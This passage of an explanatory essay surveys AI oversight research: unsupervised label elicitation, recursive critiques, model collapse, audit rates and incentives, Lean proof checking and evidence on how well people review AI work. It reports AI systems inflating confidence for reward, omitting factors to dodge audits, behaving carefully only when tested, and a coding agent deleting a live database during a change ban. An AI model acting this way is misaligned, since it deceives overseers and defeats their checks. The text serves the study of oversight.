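| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

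People guessed the blogger's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so the method can bring out abilities that human labellers lack.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model did the scoring, and people had written the standard, which was to prefer the more "helpful, harmless, and honest" reply.

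The search can recover from bad initial labels only if there are few of them. Accuracy fell moderately when all eight initial labels were wrong, but the search often got stuck when every example started with a random label.

The method also can't find a standard that the model has no reason to consider. In one test, the "better" poem was whichever mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such results by treating the original model as a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing the task. Its theory predicts success when these beliefs closely match the process that produced the data. The paper calls the procedure semi-supervised because the original training is part of it.

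The search may also find a coherent set of labels for the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One of these methods needs less computation than the search and is about as accurate. When the text mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked which political statements were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

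Methods also struggled when malicious examples were rare. The researchers tested whether methods could separate safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on examples of which at least 99% were safe. Given one safe and one malicious sequence, most methods ranked them correctly no more than 75% of the time. A method that instead learnt from labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, reached 87% with the larger of two models but only 67% with the smaller.

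The methods' confidence was also about as high for political opinions as for mathematics, although the opinions had no correct label. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct labels.

### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question, then gives their own. A second-level critic also reads two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic reads two second-level critiques as well.

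The method worked well when people did everything. On 64 school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83%, 91% and 94% after one, two and three levels of critique. A third-level critique takes about as much work as seven answers, but a majority vote of seven answers was right only 86% of the time. The advantage was smaller on other tasks. On civil service exam questions, second-level critics were right 85.9% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a vote that took the same amount of work, a difference of one or two questions.

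In a second experiment, people judged answers and critiques from Qwen models on questions where the models outperformed them. In 10 of 12 comparisons, people were 1.6 to 8.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI outputs they judged. But in three of the four settings, third-level critics did worse than second-level ones. The researchers had also used the answer key to remove questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so people never saw the ones where every AI answer was wrong.

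AI critics were much less useful. This table shows how often a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave the right answer, depending on the two answers or critiques it was judging:

| The two inputs | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

When its inputs agreed, the model almost always kept their answer. When one was right and the other wrong, it did only slightly better than chance. Google's Gemma 2 9B corrected 13.6% of the pairs in which both inputs were wrong at the first level, but only 2.7% at the third. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better critics. People may have done better because they knew things the models didn't.

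### Training on generated data

Models can also decay when they train on text that earlier models wrote, which researchers described as model collapse in 2024. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each generation learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if a model reproduces the fact at the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of its 1,000 documents will contain it, leaving the next model no way to learn it.

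Keeping some original data helps. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small language model predicted text better when 10% of the original data was kept. They also cite work showing that errors can stay bounded if each generation trains on all the original and previously generated data. Errors are less reliably bounded if each generation trains only on a fixed-size sample of that data. The original data act as an anchor, but only for the information they contain.

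Another remedy is to have a verifier reject bad generated data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression, a simple statistical model. Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the model converges to the verifier's own estimate, which is correct only if the verifier is unbiased.

For example, suppose the true value is 50, the verifier's estimate is 60, and the model's first estimate is 30. If each round moves the model halfway to the verifier's estimate, its next four estimates are 45, 52.5, about 56 and about 58. The error falls from 20 to 2.5 in two rounds, then grows towards 10 as the estimates pass 50 and approach 60. That is still less than the original error. If the verifier's estimate were 80, the error would eventually approach 30, which is more than the original error. Generating more data in each round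 reduces random error but doesn't remove the verifier's bias.

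## How little outside checking is enough, and whether it must be human

A model that gets a verifier's verdict in every round eventually adopts the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Most overseers would get much less outside information. How much they need depends on how they use it. Overturning a wrong consensus may require the truth on a tenth of all verdicts, while rewarding honest work or estimating an error rate can take far less.

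### When checked answers compete with votes

Suppose judges vote in layers like von Neumann's gates, each taking the majority of three verdicts from the layer before. With probability d, however, a judge copies the ground truth instead of voting. If a is the share of wrong verdicts in one layer, and e is the chance that a voting judge reports the opposite of the majority, the share of wrong verdicts in the next layer is

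(1 − d) × (e + (1 − 2e)(3a² − 2a³)).

When e is 0, a wrong consensus can last only if some a above zero satisfies a = (1 − d)(3a² − 2a³). Dividing both sides by a gives

1 = (1 − d)(3a − 2a²).

The expression 3a − 2a² has a maximum of 9/8, at a = 3/4, so the equation has no solution if 1 − d is below 8/9. The wrong stable state therefore disappears once d exceeds 1/9, or about 11.1%. With e = 0.01, it disappears at about 10.4%, because the judges' random errors also weaken the wrong consensus.

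If every verdict is wrong at the start and e is 0, the layers end up as follows:

| Share of judges who copy the truth | Error rate after many layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 94% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 12% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% |

Recovery is slow just above the threshold. The error rate takes 31 layers to fall below 2% when d is 12%, but only 10 layers when d is 20%.

The outside source doesn't have to be perfect. If it is wrong 30% of the time, at random, the threshold rises from 11.1% to about 17.5%, and the judges then settle at an error rate of about 6%. Systematic errors are more harmful because the equations are symmetric between right and wrong. If the source is always wrong about one rare command, checks frequent enough to correct a wrong consensus elsewhere would also overturn a correct consensus about that command.

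Toom's grid erases occasional truthful corrections just as it erases other faults. In Gács's simulation, an island of 1s shrank even though faults set 4% of cells to 1 at every step. Correcting 4% of cells at every step would therefore not save even an existing patch of right answers.

Both examples assume that a checked answer counts for no more than an unchecked one. Suppose instead that each checked answer carries a mark, and that any judge who sees a marked answer adopts it and passes on the mark. Checking one verdict in 1,000 would then correct nearly all the judges within nine layers. But a single forged mark would spread just as fast, so the system would have to protect the marks perfectly.

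These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured such a threshold for real AI overseers, which can also weigh evidence and ask for reasons.

### When checks change what pays

Fewer outside answers are needed if an overseer's reward depends on them, because an overseer that knows any answer might be tested has a reason to be careful with all of them.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out how rare the tests can be. Their main example is a class where students grade one another's essays. Teaching assistants regrade a random share of the essays. Students earn a reward that depends on how well they agree with the assistants on those essays, and a fixed reward for each of the others. Careful grading pays if the chance of a check is more than

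c / (H − L),

where c is the cost of the effort, H is the average reward for a careful grade when an assistant checks it, and L is the best average reward for a careless one. If the effort costs 1 point and H − L is 20 points, checks on just over 5% of essays are enough. If H − L is 200 points, 0.5% will do. There is no fixed minimum like 1/9, because higher stakes make up for rarer checks.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment rule that makes honesty the best policy on average at any audit rate above zero. Payments depend more on luck when audits are rare, because their variance grows in proportion to one divided by the audit rate. At an audit rate of 1%, each audited answer has to count a hundred times as much as it would if every answer were audited, so two equally honest agents can earn very different amounts. The proof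 assumes that agents care only about their average payoff and that the designer knows exactly what they gain by exaggerating.

Zhou and colleagues also showed that incentives affect what language models report. When models were told that they would benefit if their answer was chosen for further use, and that confidence determined the choice, they raised their stated confidence by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test, models had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. Exaggeration or understatement moved 75% of reports across the selection cutoff under a standard scoring rule, compared with 0.8% under the new rule. The payoffs were described in the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what models would learn if the payoffs were rewards in training.

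An overseer must not be able to avoid a check by reporting less. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers models that report which factors influenced an answer. If the auditor checks only the factors a model mentions, the model can avoid being checked by mentioning none. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for checks chosen without regard to the report made honest reporting a better strategy than hiding everything in almost every case tested.

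Each audit can also be small. In simulations for *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), checking one randomly chosen type of claim per audit kept outcomes about as safe as full audits did, because agents couldn't predict which type the auditor would choose.

Science relies on a similar mechanism. Nobody can look up the right theory in advance, but scientists can check whether an idea predicts the results of experiments or solves practical problems. These outcome signals settle only some questions directly, but markets extend their influence because investors can profit by backing a good idea long before anyone knows whether it works. A comparable method for AI would train models to forecast outcomes, then reward ideas that change the forecasts. But outcome signals can't fully explain scientific progress, since philosophers rarely run experiments and many scientists share their results because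 they care about the problem.

One untested hypothesis is that a small number of experiments would also remove the false equilibria in peer prediction, such as the one where everyone reverses every report. Suppose two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and earn 0.32 points per question whether both are honest or both reverse their reports. An experiment then tests 1% of their answers, adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. Both reviewers now earn slightly more if both are honest than if both reverse. But if only one became honest, that reviewer would lose 1.40 points per question by disagreeing with the other. The false equilibrium therefore survives unless each test adds or subtracts about 88 points instead of one.

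If untested answers earn a fixed amount, nobody loses anything by disagreeing, and honesty earns more however little is at stake in the checks, as long as it takes no extra effort. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that every peer prediction scheme they examined, when combined with spot checks, needed at least as many checks as spot checking alone. Students in a peer prediction scheme could all grade by something easy to see, such as an essay's length, and the spot checks would then have to outweigh the rewards for agreeing.

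Rewards can make an overseer more honest or careful, but they can't supply knowledge it lacks. A model that learns to please its grader may learn to recognise tests and be careful only during them.

### What a clean audit shows

Checks can also measure how often overseers are wrong. Suppose someone checks 300 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The audit therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if n checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 checks and a limit of one in a million takes 3 million.

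The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many verdicts the overseers produce. The same 300 checks are enough for ten thousand verdicts or ten billion, so audits remain practical when AI systems produce too many verdicts to review in full.

The sample has to match the cases that matter, though. Suppose a rare command appears in one code change in 1,000 and reviewers are wrong about it 90% of the time. A random sample of 300 changes then has a 76% chance of containing none of these mistakes. Three checks on changes that use the command would almost certainly expose the problem, but someone has to suspect the command first. The limit also applies only to the period the audit covers, and a new model or a new kind of task requires another audit.

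Each check also has to be thorough enough to find an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model reviewed drafts based on companies' financial statements and could look up a limited number of lines. It found none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If each check finds only 48% of errors, 300 checks that find no errors put the upper limit on the true error rate at about 2.1%, compared with 1% if each check found every error.

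A system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much human checking it needs. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### How far apart checks can be

In a long task, the timing of the checks matters as well as their number. Li and colleagues choose the spacing by setting a target τ for the chance that a stretch of work contains no errors before anyone corrects it. If each step is right with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were right, a stretch of L steps meets the target as long as pᴸ is at least τ. The longest such stretch is

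L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the limit is 13 steps. Raising p to 0.99 extends it to 68, while raising τ to 0.9 instead cuts it to 2.

The target applies to each stretch, so the total risk still grows with the length of the task. In the earlier example, where checks every 13 steps repair 99% of wrong states, the upper bound on the chance that at least one check leaves an error behind rises from 3.8% over 100 steps to about 31% over 1,000.

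In the same model, there is surprisingly little reason to check along the way. If someone checks only once, after all 100 steps, and still repairs 99% of wrong states, the final result is wrong at most 1% of the time. The 3.8% figure for regular checks is higher because it counts a failure at any check, even if a later check would repair it.

The case for regular checks therefore rests on what the calculation leaves out. A person who sees only the end of a long task may find far fewer than 99% of the errors, and some mistakes can't be undone. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a live database during a ban on changes. They recommend checks before irreversible actions and leave open whether other intermediate checks are worthwhile.

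### A proof checker as the anchor

The clearest example of a non-human anchor comes from mathematics in 2026. On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release contained no paper, only source code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

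MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof's code ran to about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months. Yet the organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. They could do this without trusting Claude or Alpöge because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

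Someone still had to decide what to prove. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the organisations declared both the statement and the proof correct. These are separate judgements because, as *The AI Architect* explains, Lean guarantees that a proof follows from a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone accidentally wrote a version of the hypothesis about numbers that are both greater than 1 and less than 0, Lean would accept a proof of it, because no such numbers exist and the statement would be trivially true.

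Checking the statement is much easier than checking the proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state formally, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century. Lean checks the proof, which people could not read themselves, so they only have to read the statement. The anchor consists of Lean, the definitions in its library and the people who confirm that the statement is right.

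People who write security policies or financial contracts have a harder task, because there is no agreed formal statement to start from. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argues that making proofs easier to produce will help here too, since people can write a statement, see what follows from it, and revise it. This should work well when a bad statement has consequences that people recognise as wrong. It would help less with alignment, which nobody can state precisely.

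### Whether people must set the goals

Li and colleagues argue that the anchor must ultimately be human because of authority, not because people are better at checking. In their view, sensors, databases and computer programs can supply missing facts, and AI can do much of the analysis. But if an AI system is meant to serve people, only people or their institutions have the authority to set or change its goals. For example, an AI could predict that a city would prefer a new transport policy, but the prediction would not by itself authorise the policy.

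Another argument for human checking is that somebody has to answer for the results. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that it was possible to claim a discount after the trip, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that defense. Similar reasoning supports human approval of medical and judicial decisions, where the rules require a person who can be held responsible.

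This is a good argument about who should decide what an AI system is for. It follows almost directly from the assumption that the system serves people, so no gain in AI capability would undermine it. But it gives no reason to think people can tell whether the system is meeting its goals. For example, someone can have the right to set a drug's maximum dose and still be worse than a machine at measuring the dose.

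Li and colleagues also draw on mathematical logic. Gödel proved that a consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Turing studied what happens if mathematicians keep adding the unproved statement of consistency as a new axiom, and found that no mechanical test can always determine which continuations are valid. This supports the claim that rules sometimes need outside input, but it doesn't show that the input must be human, since nobody has shown that people can always make the right choice either.

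Authority also means little if the people who hold it don't understand what they are approving. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work, and quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

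One proposal is to audit the people instead of the code. An independent auditor would pick an experiment or a software change, and the people responsible for it would have to explain it without help from AI, as in an oral thesis defence. They would need to understand the design and the code's behaviour thoroughly, and the findings well. If they failed, work on that part would stop until they could explain it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release anything.

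Comprehension audits could work by sampling, and people would probably study their work more closely if they knew they might have to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But nobody has yet shown that these audits make AI development safer. They also don't require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because the field doesn't understand this well enough. A team could therefore pass the audit and still miss a hidden flaw in the model's goals.

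### How well people check

Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 AI systems in use, in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone.

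The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. When the same experiment tested them on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

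Generative AI has not changed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled results from 420 newer papers and found that AI improved people's performance by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller group of results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so these findings also depend on limited human checking.

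These experiments measure average performance on tasks where researchers know the answers, so they don't show that removing people would make AI systems safer. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent a rare disaster or notice that the AI is pursuing the wrong goal. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task, which suggests giving people the checks they are best at instead of the final say on everything.

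More direct evidence on catching mistakes is discouraging. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent, which sometimes made mistakes that the automatic tests didn't detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 of these mistakes (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they were highly confident that their program met all the requirements.

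Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants were more alert just after an obvious failure. They fixed half the hidden defects when these came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when they completed a task with correct code in between.

In the layered voting model, overturning a wrong consensus requires checking 11% of all verdicts against a perfect source. If people instead fixed 39% of the wrong verdicts they reviewed and never made a right one wrong, they would have to review about 28%. People could not review that much of a large AI system's output.

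People may also become worse at checking the more they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that constant requests for approval make people stop paying attention, and that relying on AI erodes the skills they need to notice its mistakes. If developers then train models on these careless approvals, later models will learn from them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people stop and think at important moments, rotating reviewers to avoid fatigue, and regular practice without AI.

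Most of the evidence comes from short experiments. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on human oversight has relied heavily on artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments. Professional reviewers with more time and better tools might do much better than the participants in these experiments.

On factual questions, a human checker is one fallible anchor among several. A proof checker is better when the claim can be stated precisely, and an experiment is better when someone can run one safely. Human judgement is hardest to replace when neither is possible, such as when deciding whether an AI's research plan is safe. An organisation can estimate how well its reviewers do by planting known defects in the work they review, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, but this measures only how often reviewers catch the kinds of defects that somebody thought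 to plant.
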